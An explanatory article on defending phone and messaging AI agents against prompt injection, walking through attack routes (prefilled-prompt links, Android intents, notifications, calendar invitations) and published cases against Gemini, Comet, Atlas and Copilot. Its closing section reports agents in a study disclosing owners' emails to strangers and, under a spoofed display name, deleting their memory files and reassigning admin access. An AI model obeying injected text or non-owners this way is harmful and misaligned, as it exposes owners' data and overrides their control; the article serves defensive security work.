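# Sandboxing AI agents that can be reached from mobile browsers and messaging apps

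## How outside text becomes instructions to an assistant

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can send messages, open pages, run code or change settings. On a phone, people usually call it an assistant. Its owner might ask it to read out the morning's messages, find a booking in their email and turn down the heating. Most of these tasks require it to read text written by other people, some of them strangers. If a stranger writes a sentence that looks like an order, the assistant may carry it out.

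Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits the files, network, processes and sessions an agent can access. It contains only part of the damage from prompt injection, because the owner may have installed the assistant to send messages or unlock doors, and an attacker's instructions go through the same permitted tools as the owner's.

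### Tool calls and the context window

A language model only produces text. An agent acts in the world through ordinary code around the model, called the runtime, which parses that text and acts on it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is a program with a fixed set of arguments, such as one that searches the web or sends an email. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is structured output that names the tool and fills in the arguments. The runtime then runs the program.

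In one example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime assembles a system prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and relevant memory, such as where the user lives. It adds the user's request and sends everything to the model as a list. The model returns a call to the weather service. The runtime makes the call, appends the forecast to the list and sends the longer list back. The model then returns a call that writes the file. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

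All of this has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. Appending the forecast is the important step for security because it puts text from a company the user may never have heard of in the same list as the user's request and the developer's instructions. If the task had been to read a web page, the page's author would have supplied that text. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted data in one shared context.

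### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning to security professionals who thought they had met this problem before. Written by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, it compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a flaw that web developers have known about for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program pastes what a visitor types into a web form straight into an SQL command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will execute it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

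A language model processes a developer's instructions and a stranger's web page in the same way. It receives both as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. In David C's words, there is "only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job's requirements. If a candidate adds a hidden line telling the system to approve the CV for interview, the model may obey the line instead of assessing it.

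Developers can hint at the difference between instructions and data by training models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, putting markers around outside text, and running detectors over it. David C accepts that some of these techniques make an attack harder, but each adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make, and a marker, for example, is just more tokens. A line in the system prompt that forbids the model to obey web pages has the same weakness. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies such guidance, so text that arrives later can override it.

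Running the model on the owner's own device does not by itself prevent these attacks either. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, published by the browser maker Brave in June 2026, describes tests of two products, one in the cloud and one entirely on a Mac. When asked to summarise a web page, the cloud service instead followed hidden text on the page and sent its conversation history to a form that the testers controlled. The Mac program, which only suggests the next words while its user types, suggested false ones after taking in a doctored document. This second failure did less harm because the program could not act by itself. The testers chose both products themselves, so the results do not show how often such attacks work.

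David C is slightly inconsistent about whether prompt injection can be fixed, writing in one place that it may never be fully mitigated and in another that it can't be. His argument is about how current models work, so it doesn't prove that every future design will be vulnerable. Pirch and colleagues think robust models are infeasible "in the foreseeable future". Whether a fix is impossible or just not foreseeable hardly matters to someone who has to secure an assistant this year.

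### Direct injection, indirect injection and the confused deputy

In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model, for instance by messaging a chat bot. In an indirect injection, the attacker writes something that the system will later process on another person's behalf. The hidden line in the CV and the text on Brave's test page are both indirect injections. Google's help page for phone users, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, lists websites, in-app content, emails, documents and multimedia as possible carriers, and warns that the agent can read instructions that may be invisible to the user.

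An assistant steered by a stranger's text is what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. If the assistant can open its owner's mailbox, the stranger can reach the mail through it without the password.

Engineers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, for example by making the program check whose request it is carrying out before it uses its own rights. A language model has no dependable way to make that check because all requests reach it in one stream. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to assume that, at worst, an injection could do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The main protections should be deterministic, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule whatever the model has just read. He adds that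 a language model may be the wrong component for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Gemini on Android and OpenClaw

Two systems show how much authority such a deputy can hold. The first is Gemini, Google's assistant for Android phones. *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026) reported on 28 September that the retirement of the older Google Assistant, which had begun at the start of the month, seemed to be reaching phones widely. According to Google, Gemini can send WhatsApp messages and place WhatsApp calls, but it cannot read the message history inside WhatsApp. It reads and answers new messages through the phone's notifications, using a component called Device assistance, which 9to5Google identifies as the former Utilities. The same component opens websites and apps and changes phone settings, according to Google's *Control your Android mobile device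 & apps with Utilities*. Google says Gemini can also find and summarise information in Gmail, and its help pages cover using Gemini with calendar events and smart-home devices. On certain recent Pixel and Samsung phones, a beta feature called screen automation lets Gemini operate other apps by reading their screens and tapping on them.

OpenClaw is an open-source gateway, an always-on program that connects messaging accounts to an agent and its tools. People run it on their own computer or server. One OpenClaw process can serve WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Slack, iMessage and other channels at once, and its owner can link a phone to it for camera, screen and voice. The OpenClaw Foundation, an independent nonprofit, develops it. Pirch and colleagues report that it was released in November 2025 and that by May 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub and over 100 entries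 in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

An OpenClaw agent can have far more power over a computer than Gemini has over a phone. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and, if given access to a channel, message anyone. OpenClaw's defaults for incoming messages are stricter. According to its *Security* page, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, which the owner has to approve before any of the sender's messages reach the model.

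### Why an assistant that answers only its owner is still within reach

Pairing controls who can talk to the agent, but not who wrote the pages, emails and documents it reads afterwards.

A route is any path by which outside text reaches the agent's context. On a phone, the routes that matter include the mobile browser, data passed between apps, and messages. In the browser, anyone who writes a page or link can supply text. The operating system also passes data between apps through notifications, deep links and intents. An assistant can read notifications once the owner grants it access. A deep link opens a particular function of an installed app and may carry data from whoever wrote the link. Intents are Android messages that one app, or a web page through the browser, uses to ask another app to do something. People can also send text through chat, mail and the calendar, often with only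 a phone number or an address.

An agent is attacker-reachable when someone with no access to the user's device or accounts can place text in its context. The model may well ignore the text, but the term still applies. Suppose an owner restricts an OpenClaw agent to their own Telegram account and asks it to summarise an article. Whoever wrote the article now has text in the agent's context. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that prompt injection can happen "even if only you can message the bot", and lists search results, emails, attachments and pasted logs as other sources of such text.

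Gemini may still receive WhatsApp messages through notifications after an owner disconnects WhatsApp, which the owner might reasonably not expect. Google cautions that Gemini can access notifications for as long as Device assistance stays connected. Researchers at SafeBreach got instructions into Gemini through crafted notifications from messaging apps, and earlier through calendar invitations, according to The Hacker News (2026) and OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026). Google has since patched the notification flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone used it in the wild.

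OpenClaw's developers say that everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares its authority. Through indirect injection, anyone whose text the agent reads also gets at least a chance at that authority.

### One phone, one owner, one stranger

A hypothetical assistant runs on one person's Android phone. It reads WhatsApp notifications and mail, and it browses with the owner's logins, so a shop's website treats its visits as the owner's. It also sends messages in the owner's name and controls smart-home devices, including the heating and the front-door lock. It accepts requests only from the owner. The assistant is a composite, but Gemini already offers most of these capabilities.

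A stranger sends the owner a WhatsApp message that appears to be about a parcel but includes an instruction for the assistant. When the owner later asks for new messages, the runtime calls the notification tool and adds the result, including the stranger's instruction, to the model's input. The model should then summarize the messages, but if the injection works, it outputs a tool call instead. The call is well-formed and requests a permitted tool, so it looks the same to the runtime as one the owner had prompted.

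The stranger who sent the message has installed nothing on the phone and knows none of the passwords. Depending on the tools available at that moment, the assistant might still message the owner's contacts, order from a shop where the owner is logged in, or open a door for them. An assistant that could only read and summarize the message would, at worst, produce a bad summary. The danger comes from combining private data, untrusted text and the power to act.

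### Assuming that some injections succeed

It is sensible to assume that a prompt injection will eventually succeed. OpenClaw's developers assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, and they close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted, much as an operating system has to stay secure even when a user falls for a phishing email. Google tells users of screen automation that its safeguards "don't guarantee protection against all risks".

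Models are improving. OpenClaw describes the leading ones as substantially more resistant than before and recommends a strong model as the first and cheapest layer of defence, though measured attack success rates still vary widely between models. But the same guidance notes that human attackers who adapt their wording still break models that do well on fixed tests. The stranger with the parcel message can try again tomorrow with little effort. It is therefore useful to judge any measure by what it prevents once the model has produced the harmful tool call.

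OpenClaw's developers put identity (who can talk to the agent) first, scope (where it can act) second, and the model (how well it resists manipulation) last. A fuller defense starts by listing the routes by which outside text reaches the agent, because an owner who has forgotten about notifications will not guard them. The defender then decides who may give instructions. Ordinary code has to record each text's provenance, meaning who wrote it and by which route it arrived, because nobody can rely on the model to keep track. The defender can use that record to narrow the permission scope, the set of tools, accounts, data and recipients that the agent may use in a given run. Next, the defender sandboxes the remaining code and browser sessions, and adds checks on what the agent sends out and what it saves to memory. Some actions will still need the owner's approval, and the defender has to design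 those requests so that the owner can judge them. Finally, the defender tests the assembled system, with a stranger's message among the first things to try.

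## Listing every route by which outside text reaches the agent

The inventory is a table with one row per route. Whoever draws it up needs the assistant's settings, its list of tools and, if the developer will share it, the app's code.

The list starts with the agent's tools, because any tool that returns text is a route. Some are easy to overlook. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, a study of attacks on Gemini, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) warn that someone could list a fake restaurant on Google Maps with a prompt in its name, which an assistant could then read when searching for somewhere to eat.

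The next entries are the accounts and permissions that the owner has granted, such as mail, shared drives and access to notifications. Other programs can also pass text to the app through the operating system. On Android, most of these routes appear in the app's manifest, a file that declares its components and the links it opens. The last entries are whatever the runtime loads into every conversation, chiefly saved memory. Some set-ups need extra entries because web pages may be able to connect to an OpenClaw gateway on the same computer, some agents open links by themselves, and an assistant that operates other apps reads whatever is on their screens.

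It helps to break each route into fields. An email has a sender's name, a subject, a body and perhaps an attachment, and the sender chooses all of them. The model reads the subject as text, just as it reads the body, even though a developer may think of the subject as a label. Nassi and colleagues put most of the attacks they demonstrated in the titles of calendar invitations.

### Four things to record

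The first column lists the widest group that can write to the route. For a messaging app, that is usually anyone who has the phone number, even if nearly all the messages come from friends. Settings can change this group. Google Calendar, for example, can be set to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the owner has responded by email.

The second column lists what the owner has to do before the text reaches the model. Counting taps is misleading because owners do some of these things all day anyway. Nassi and colleagues score the owner's part from 0 to 3. An attack scores 3 if it needs nothing from the owner, 2 if it needs a frequent action (such as asking about upcoming meetings), 1 if it needs a less usual request (such as asking for recent documents), and 0 if it needs extensive help. They call their own attacks "1/2-click" because the owner has to act,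 but only by doing something they would have done anyway.

The third column shows whether the agent runs as soon as the text arrives or waits for a request. An agent that summarises each message on arrival lets the sender choose when it runs, even in the middle of the night. Nassi and colleagues expect attacks of this kind and cite Apple Intelligence's automatic notification summaries as an example of a feature that would be exposed.

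The fourth column lists what the agent can see and do once the text arrives. Text normally stays in the context window for the rest of the conversation, so the entry has to cover every tool the agent could call before the conversation ends.

A defender can check the finished table by sending a harmless made-up phrase through each route and searching the log of what the model received. If the phrase reached the model by a route that has no row, the table is incomplete. Adding a tool or connecting an account is a good reason to repeat the check.

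### Links that carry a ready-made prompt

A web address can end with a question mark and a set of named values, known as query parameters. Search engines put the search terms in one, so a link can open a page of results. Links to many assistants can carry a whole prompt in the same way, often in a parameter called q, which the assistant's page reads when it loads. Microsoft (2026) lists such link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

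The page's code takes the value of q from the link and puts it where the owner would type, and some assistants then submit it. The runtime now holds a user message in the owner's logged-in session, and unless the developer has kept a separate record, nothing shows that a stranger wrote it. The security researcher Olejnik, in *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers*, describes such a link as first-party "user intent", meaning that opening it amounts to issuing the prompt. This makes a link more dangerous than the same words on a web page, because any training to put the user's instructions first now helps the attacker.

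The browser security company LayerX demonstrated the problem in October 2025 on Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity that can connect to its user's mail and calendar. A crafted link opened the assistant with a prompt already filled in. LayerX also set a parameter in the link, meant to select a collection of sources, to a value Comet did not recognise, which made the assistant consult the user's stored memory instead of searching the web. Following the prompt, the assistant then encoded what it found and sent it to LayerX's server. Perplexity had a check against sending out sensitive data, but the encoding bypassed it.

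LayerX is inconsistent about how much data the attack could take. In one place it describes emails and appointments that the assistant had helped to write, and in another it describes copying every message in a connected account. LayerX reported the flaw on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could find no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". Even the narrower claim seems to deserve a better response, since a link from a stranger should not be able to start a search of what the assistant remembers about a user.

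ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, had a related weakness in its address bar, which accepts both web addresses and commands to the agent. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) showed that a string could look like a web address but be too malformed for the browser to open. Atlas then treated the whole string as a command and trusted it as if the user had written it. An attacker could put such a string behind a "Copy link" button for the user to paste into the address bar.

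In the demonstration, the agent only opened the website of NeuralTrust, Jordà's employer. Jordà also mentions deleting files from Google Drive, but as a hypothetical. NeuralTrust published the flaw on the day it found it, so OpenAI had no time to respond first. Jordà recommends that browsers make users choose between navigating and asking the agent, and never fall back from one to the other without telling them. This advice applies to any phone browser that uses one bar for both, especially because a narrow screen may show only the start of a long address.

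Companies have already used prefilled links to promote themselves. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and law. Typically, a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website opened the reader's assistant with a prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

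Every case Microsoft found involved a real business, including one security vendor. The businesses needed little skill, because a free software package supplies the buttons. Its promoters advertise it as a way to build "presence in AI memory". Worse, many of these sites have comment sections, and an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust what strangers post there.

Microsoft's count shows that people are trying to change assistants' memories, but Microsoft does not report how many attempts succeeded. The results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier in Copilot. The sample came only from links in email traffic, so it is weak evidence of how common the buttons are on the web as a whole.

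Microsoft advises people to hover over a link and read where it leads before clicking. Phone users can't hover with a finger, but a long press usually shows the address. A prompt several hundred characters into that address may still be out of sight.

### From a tapped link to an open app

Prefilled links matter more when they open an assistant app, because the app may have permissions that a web page lacks. On Android, a link gets from the browser to the app in five steps.

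1. The owner taps a link on a web page. It may be an ordinary https address, or it may begin with a custom scheme, a prefix that an app's developer has made up for the app.
2. The browser builds an intent. Its action is VIEW, which means roughly "show this to the user", and its data is the complete address, query parameters included. The browser also adds a category called BROWSABLE.
3. Android compares the intent with the intent filters in the manifests of installed apps. An intent filter declares which actions, categories, schemes and web domains a component accepts.
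4. If it finds a match, Android starts the matching activity, which is a component with a screen. If several apps match, it may ask the owner to choose.
5. The activity receives the address and the app's own code reads the parameters. Android has no opinion about what happens next. The code can put the text in an input box or run it.

Two settings decide whether an outsider can get as far as the fifth step. A component is "exported" if other apps may start it, and an app that targets Android 12 or later must declare this explicitly for any component with an intent filter. A component is "browsable" if its filter includes the BROWSABLE category, which lets links on web pages reach it. For the inventory, any installed app can write to an exported component by sending it an intent, even if ordinary web links cannot reach it. If the component is also browsable, anyone who can put a link in front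 of the owner can write to it too.

Android sends a verified https link straight to an app only after checking a file on the link's website. The developer places the file there, and it names the app and the certificate that signs it. Custom schemes have no such check. Two apps can claim the same scheme, so a hostile app may receive links meant for the assistant, along with any data they contain.

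Verification therefore protects against the wrong app opening a link, but anyone can still add their own prompt to a link that uses a genuine domain. In *SearchLeak* (2026), the data-security company Varonis describes using this to attack the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of Microsoft's assistant. The link led to a real Microsoft address, so tools that filter suspicious links were unlikely to block it. One click started a search of the victim's mailbox, and the same method could reach calendars and company files. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

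The iPhone has close equivalents. Apple calls verified links universal links, and they also depend on a file on the website that names the app. iOS supports custom schemes too, but doesn't guarantee which app will open if two claim the same one. Safari asks before it follows a custom scheme into an app, but its prompt names only the app and doesn't show the text the link carries. iOS has no "exported" setting. Other apps can pass text to an iPhone app through its links, the share menu, or actions that its developer offers to Siri and Shortcuts. Apple's framework for those actions, App Intents, has little to do with Android's intents.

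### Incoming text is a draft

An assistant app must treat text arriving from outside as a draft, which becomes a prompt only when the owner submits it.

Two findings about Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, show how much that keystroke matters. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a version that ran the contents of q as if the user had typed them and pressed Enter. One click started a leak of personal data that continued after the user closed the chat. In Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), q on its own only filled the input box, and the user still had to press Enter. Varonis does not explain the difference, but the two tests may have used different versions.

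An undocumented second parameter bypassed the safer behaviour by submitting the prompt as soon as the page loaded. Varonis learned of the parameter from Copilot's explanation of why automatic submission was impossible. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026. A developer who adopts the draft rule should therefore look for every parameter that can submit a prompt, including old ones believed to be disabled.

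The owner also has to be able to read the whole draft before approving it. OpenClaw's Mac app accepts deep links that carry a message for the agent, and it asks the owner to confirm before running one. According to *CVE-2026-26320 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the confirmation box in some versions showed only the first 240 characters, but the app ran the entire message. An attacker could start with something harmless, add blank space up to the limit, and put the real instruction after it. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.14.

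OpenClaw's repaired design is a reasonable model for other apps. It now limits the length of a message that arrives by link and ignores any parameters that set where the agent delivers its answer. The length limit matters because hardly anyone will read several pages before pressing a button, and Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link* documents links that can carry that much, roughly 14,000 characters of prompt text. Ignoring the delivery parameters matters because an owner who approves a question has not necessarily approved sending the answer to somebody else.

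The one exception in OpenClaw is a link that includes a valid secret key, which runs without confirmation so that owners can automate their own tasks. Anyone who obtains the key can write prompts that run at once, so the inventory should have a separate row for such links.

The draft rule has limits. Some people will submit a draft without reading it, and an attacker can make the opening lines look like what the owner expected. In the Atlas case, the owner did press Enter but believed they were opening a website, so an app should at least label the text as a prompt that came from a link. The rule also doesn't cover text that the agent fetches with its own tools, because that text never passes through the input box.

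### Shared text, direct intents and notifications

When an Android user shares selected text, the sending app creates an intent with the action SEND and attaches the text, and the user picks the assistant from the system's share menu. The owner usually does this deliberately, but the activity that receives shared text has to be exported, so an installed app, such as a game, can also address an intent to it directly and skip the menu. The assistant should treat the shared text as a draft in both cases.

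Even when the owner really did share an article, a stranger wrote most of the resulting prompt. If the owner adds "summarise this", those two words are the only part the owner wrote. The owner may not have read the whole article, and cannot see any text its author has hidden in it. Pasted text has the same problem.

Some Android components have no screen, including services, which work in the background, and broadcast receivers, which react to announcements from the system or other apps. A developer can export either kind. If an exported component accepts prompts, another app may be able to start the agent without anything appearing on the display. These components cannot show the prompt as a draft, so an assistant should not accept prompts from other apps through them.

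Notifications can carry outside text to the assistant without a link or an intent sent to the assistant. Once the owner has granted notification access, Android passes each new notification to the assistant as it appears, including its title and text. The grant normally covers the whole phone, so one setting can open dozens of routes. A delivery company's notification may repeat a note from the sender, and a marketplace's may quote a buyer's question. The title of a chat notification can be a name that the sender or the group's creator chose. SafeBreach used this route to deliver the messages in its notification attack on Gemini.

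An assistant that summarises or sorts notifications as they arrive can take in an attacker's text without any action by the owner. If it reads notifications only on request, the attacker has to wait for the owner to ask. iOS does not offer ordinary third-party apps a comparable way to read other apps' notifications, though Apple's own summary feature has access to them.

### Mail, calendar and documents

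In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi and colleagues describe the SafeBreach calendar attack on Gemini. They assumed an attacker who has an ordinary laptop and the victim's email address but no special knowledge of machine learning. The attacker sends an email or a calendar invitation, or shares a document, with the prompt in the email's subject, the invitation's title or the document's name. The attack begins when the victim asks Gemini about their email, meetings or files.

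The study covers 14 scenarios in five classes, which differ in how far the injected text gets from where Gemini read it.

| Threat class | What the injected text achieves | Scenarios, with the study's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's answers in one conversation | Phishing (very high); abusive messages (high); spam (medium) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Leaves an instruction in saved memory | Disinformation (low) |
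| Tool misuse | Uses other tools of the component that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Sets off a different Gemini component | Opening windows (critical); switching on the boiler (high); switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens another app on the phone | Streaming video of the user over Zoom (critical); stealing emails (critical); a self-spreading worm (critical); stealing meeting titles (very high); locating the user (high); downloading a file (medium) |

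The smart-home attacks are the most instructive for an inventory. At the time, Gemini had a central model, the orchestrator, that passed tasks to separate components for functions such as mail, calendar and home devices. Google had tried to contain these components by keeping each one's working context separate and letting only the orchestrator start another. But the orchestrator received each component's output, and the calendar component's output included event titles, so the instruction in the attacker's title reached the one part of the system that could call all the others. The instruction had no effect until the owner said something like "thanks", and then Gemini opened the windows.

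So the calendar row has to include the windows as well as the agent's ability to read and change the calendar. On Android it also has to include the phone's other apps, because Gemini could launch them. Attacks that launched apps did not work on iPhones, where Gemini lacked the permission.

Nassi and colleagues adapted their ratings from a method for assessing security risks in cars. Impact is the worst of four scores, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, covering the equipment, expertise, prior knowledge and preparation time that the attacker needs, how often the opportunity arises, and how much the victim must do. They describe scores of 3, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 2 for the typical attack, which average 2.5. An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". A fixed table combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

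All the scenarios except phishing are rated "very likely", so the ranking depends almost entirely on impact. Likelihood here means how easy an attack is to carry out, not how often anyone does it. Taking the worst of four scores also produces some odd results. The open windows rate as critical because somebody could photograph the resident through them, while the risk of burglary rates only as severe. An owner with a smart lock on the front door might rank those two risks differently.

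The study says 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its own list has ten of 14 in that range, which is 71%. Two of the 14 rest on weaker evidence than the others. For disinformation through saved memory, the study relies on an earlier demonstration by another researcher, and it describes the worm only as something an attacker could build. Videos show the other attacks working on the researchers' own accounts, but these demonstrations do not give a success rate.

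Google learned of the findings in February 2025 and responded with more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text. Nassi and colleagues estimate that a combination of defences would reduce every risk to medium or below, assuming an attacker would then need a cluster of expensive processors and months of preparation. Nobody tested that assumption, and the later success of crafted notifications against Gemini is a reason to be careful with it.

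### The inventory for the parcel-message assistant

For the assistant in the earlier example, the inventory includes two routes the owner had not thought about, a calendar and shared files, which were connected along with the mail account. In the table below, the app follows the draft rule and reads notifications only on request. It has not yet limited its tools by route, so the entries in the last column end the same way.

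| Route | Who can write to it | What the owner does first | When the agent runs | What it can see and do then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Anyone who publishes a page or comments on one | Asks about the page, or sets a task that leads there | When asked | The page and sites where the owner is logged in; every tool |
| Link with a prompt | Anyone who can show the owner a link | Taps the link, then submits the draft | On submission | Anything the owner could request; every tool |
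| Shared or pasted text | The text's author; for direct intents, any installed app | Shares or pastes the text, then submits; after a direct intent, only submits | On submission | The text and anything the owner could request; every tool |
| WhatsApp notification | Anyone with the owner's number; members of shared groups | Asks for new messages | When asked | Recent notifications; every tool |
| Other notifications | Every installed app, and anyone whose words it repeats | Asks for notifications | When asked | Recent notifications, possibly including login codes; every tool |
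| Email | Anyone with the address | Asks about mail | When asked | The mailbox; every tool |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone with the address, unless the owner has restricted invitations | Asks about the day's events | When asked | The calendar; every tool |
| Shared document | Anyone who can share a file with the account | Asks about recent files | When asked | The owner's files; every tool |
| Saved memory | Anyone whose text led the agent to save something earlier | Nothing beyond starting a conversation | With every request | The whole conversation; every tool |

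## Deciding who may give the agent instructions

The owner of an assistant has to decide three things about every sender: whether the sender's messages reach the model, whether they may start a run (one pass through the loop of model output and tool calls), and whether they count as instructions. People often treat these as one decision because an assistant with a single user seems to need only one answer, which is to allow all three for the owner and none for anyone else.

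That stops working once other people are involved. Suppose the owner of the parcel-message assistant lives with a partner. The partner's texts should be able to start a run, and the assistant should follow the partner's request to turn up the heating but not a request for the owner's bank emails. A delivery company's message has to reach the model, because the owner wants to hear about the parcel, but it should never start a run or count as an instruction.

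Ordinary code can enforce the first two decisions by checking the sender before it calls the model. The third is harder to enforce because the model already has the text by then.

### Direct messages

OpenClaw's gateway checks direct messages before they reach the model. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for this check. Under the default policy, pairing, the owner approves a stranger's code by running a command on the gateway. Codes expire after an hour, and each channel holds at most three pending requests, so a stranger with many accounts cannot overwhelm the owner with requests.

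The owner can look up pending codes on the gateway, but a familiar name in that list does not prove who made the request. It is safer to wait until the person reads out their code, for example over the phone.

The allowlist policy blocks everyone who is not already on a list and sends no codes. The open policy admits anyone, but only if the owner has also added a wildcard to the list, so one wrong setting does not make the agent public. The disabled policy ignores direct messages. A few workplace channels admit every member of the workspace by default, so each channel's settings are worth checking.

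If nobody has set an owner for privileged commands, OpenClaw gives that role to the first sender whose pairing code the person installing it approves. Later approvals only let a sender send direct messages. Someone who tests a new installation by pairing a friend first would therefore let the friend use privileged commands and answer the agent's requests to run programs.

Google Calendar's invitation settings are similar to these policies. Accepting invitations from everyone roughly matches the open policy, and accepting them only from known senders roughly matches the allowlist. Waiting for the owner's email response resembles pairing, but the owner approves a single event, whereas an OpenClaw pairing admits a person's messages from then on. The owner therefore makes more decisions with Google's setting but grants less with each one. The settings cover only the calendar, so the invitation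 email still arrives in the mailbox, where Gemini may read it when the owner asks about mail.

### Group chats

An agent on the owner's WhatsApp account can see every group the owner belongs to. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* recommends giving the agent its own phone number and accounts in most setups, mainly to limit damage and make access easier to revoke. A separate number also keeps the agent out of the owner's existing groups.

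For the groups that remain, OpenClaw's *Groups* gives the order of the checks:

1. The gateway checks whether it accepts group messages and whether this group is on its list. If not, it drops the message.
2. It checks whether the sender may trigger the agent in this group. Pairing does not count here, so a friend who can message the agent privately still needs a separate entry.
3. It checks whether the message mentions the agent. In most apps a reply to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but it does not get an unlisted sender past the second check.

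A message that doesn't mention the agent doesn't trigger it, but the gateway keeps the message as context. When an approved member next mentions the agent, the model may receive the saved messages along with the request.

By default, OpenClaw's sender lists control who can start a run in a group, but not whose quoted or older messages reach the model. A stranger in a large group can post an instruction that reaches the model when the owner later asks for a summary. The contextVisibility setting can limit these quoted and older messages to those from approved senders. A looser version also keeps any message that someone explicitly quotes or replies to, whoever wrote it.

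The default seems reasonable for a family group. In a group that strangers can join, the strict setting is safer, though the agent's summaries will then leave out some of the speakers.

### Separate sessions and shared authority

By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one session, the running conversation given to the model, so an owner can start on Telegram and continue on WhatsApp. This becomes a problem when a second person, such as the owner's partner, is allowed to message the agent. If the owner asks about a medical appointment in the morning, the details are still in the context when the partner asks something in the evening. Anything the partner pastes also stays in the context for the owner's next request. The `per-channel-peer` setting gives each sender on each channel a separate session.

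According to OpenClaw, a separate session does not limit what its sender can make the agent do, and by default an agent running outside a sandbox can list, search and read all the sessions on its gateway. One sender may therefore be able to ask the agent for another's conversation. The owner can restrict this access, but people who do not trust each other need separate gateways.

OpenClaw's gateway enforces the third decision for slash commands, short typed orders that begin with a slash. It accepts them only from authorised senders, though an empty or wildcard list effectively opens them to the whole channel. The gateway does not apply this check to ordinary sentences. Once a sender may start a run, the model receives what they write as a request, and the owner's nearest option to partial permission is to limit the tools available to that sender.

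With a configured owner and otherwise default settings, the decisions come out like this:

| Text | Reaches the model | Starts a run | Counts as an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's direct message | Yes | Yes | Yes, including privileged commands |
| Paired friend's direct message | Yes | Yes | Yes, except privileged commands |
| Stranger's direct message | No | No | No |
| Approved member's group message that mentions the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
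| Approved member's group message without a mention | Later, as context | No | It shouldn't, but that is up to the model |
| Stranger's message that an approved member quotes | Yes | Not by itself | It shouldn't, but that is up to the model |

### When the model decides whom to obey

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when models had to decide whose instructions to follow. The team ran six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine with access to Discord, email and an unrestricted shell. The agents' instructions named their owners. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. The team wanted to show that certain failures were possible and did not estimate how often they occur.

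In one case study, people asked agents they did not own to run shell commands, list and transfer files, and disclose emails. The agents complied with most requests, even those that had no clear purpose and did nothing for the owner. One researcher told an agent named Ash that an email had gone missing and that time was running out. Ash sent the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the contents of nine.

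The agents refused some requests that looked suspicious, but rewording could be enough to get past them. An agent called Jarvis refused to give out the social security number in an email, but then disclosed the whole email, including the number. Another agent, Doug, refused a request to move a file, while a third, Mira, complied with the same request from the same researcher, even though both ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

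Other attacks failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of a message made to look like a system command. Overall, the agents seem to have been better at judging whether a request looked harmful than whether the sender was entitled to make it, and a request to list some files looks harmless whoever sends it.

### Account identifiers and display names

A list of approved senders is only as reliable as the gateway's method of recognising them. Messaging apps usually give each sender at least a display name, which the user can change at will, and an account identifier, which the platform assigns and keeps constant.

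In the study's impersonation case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to Chris, the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had been talking, Ash noticed that the researcher's Discord user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted the name and tone as proof of identity. It began preparing to shut down the system. On the researcher's instructions, it also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and reassigned administrative access.

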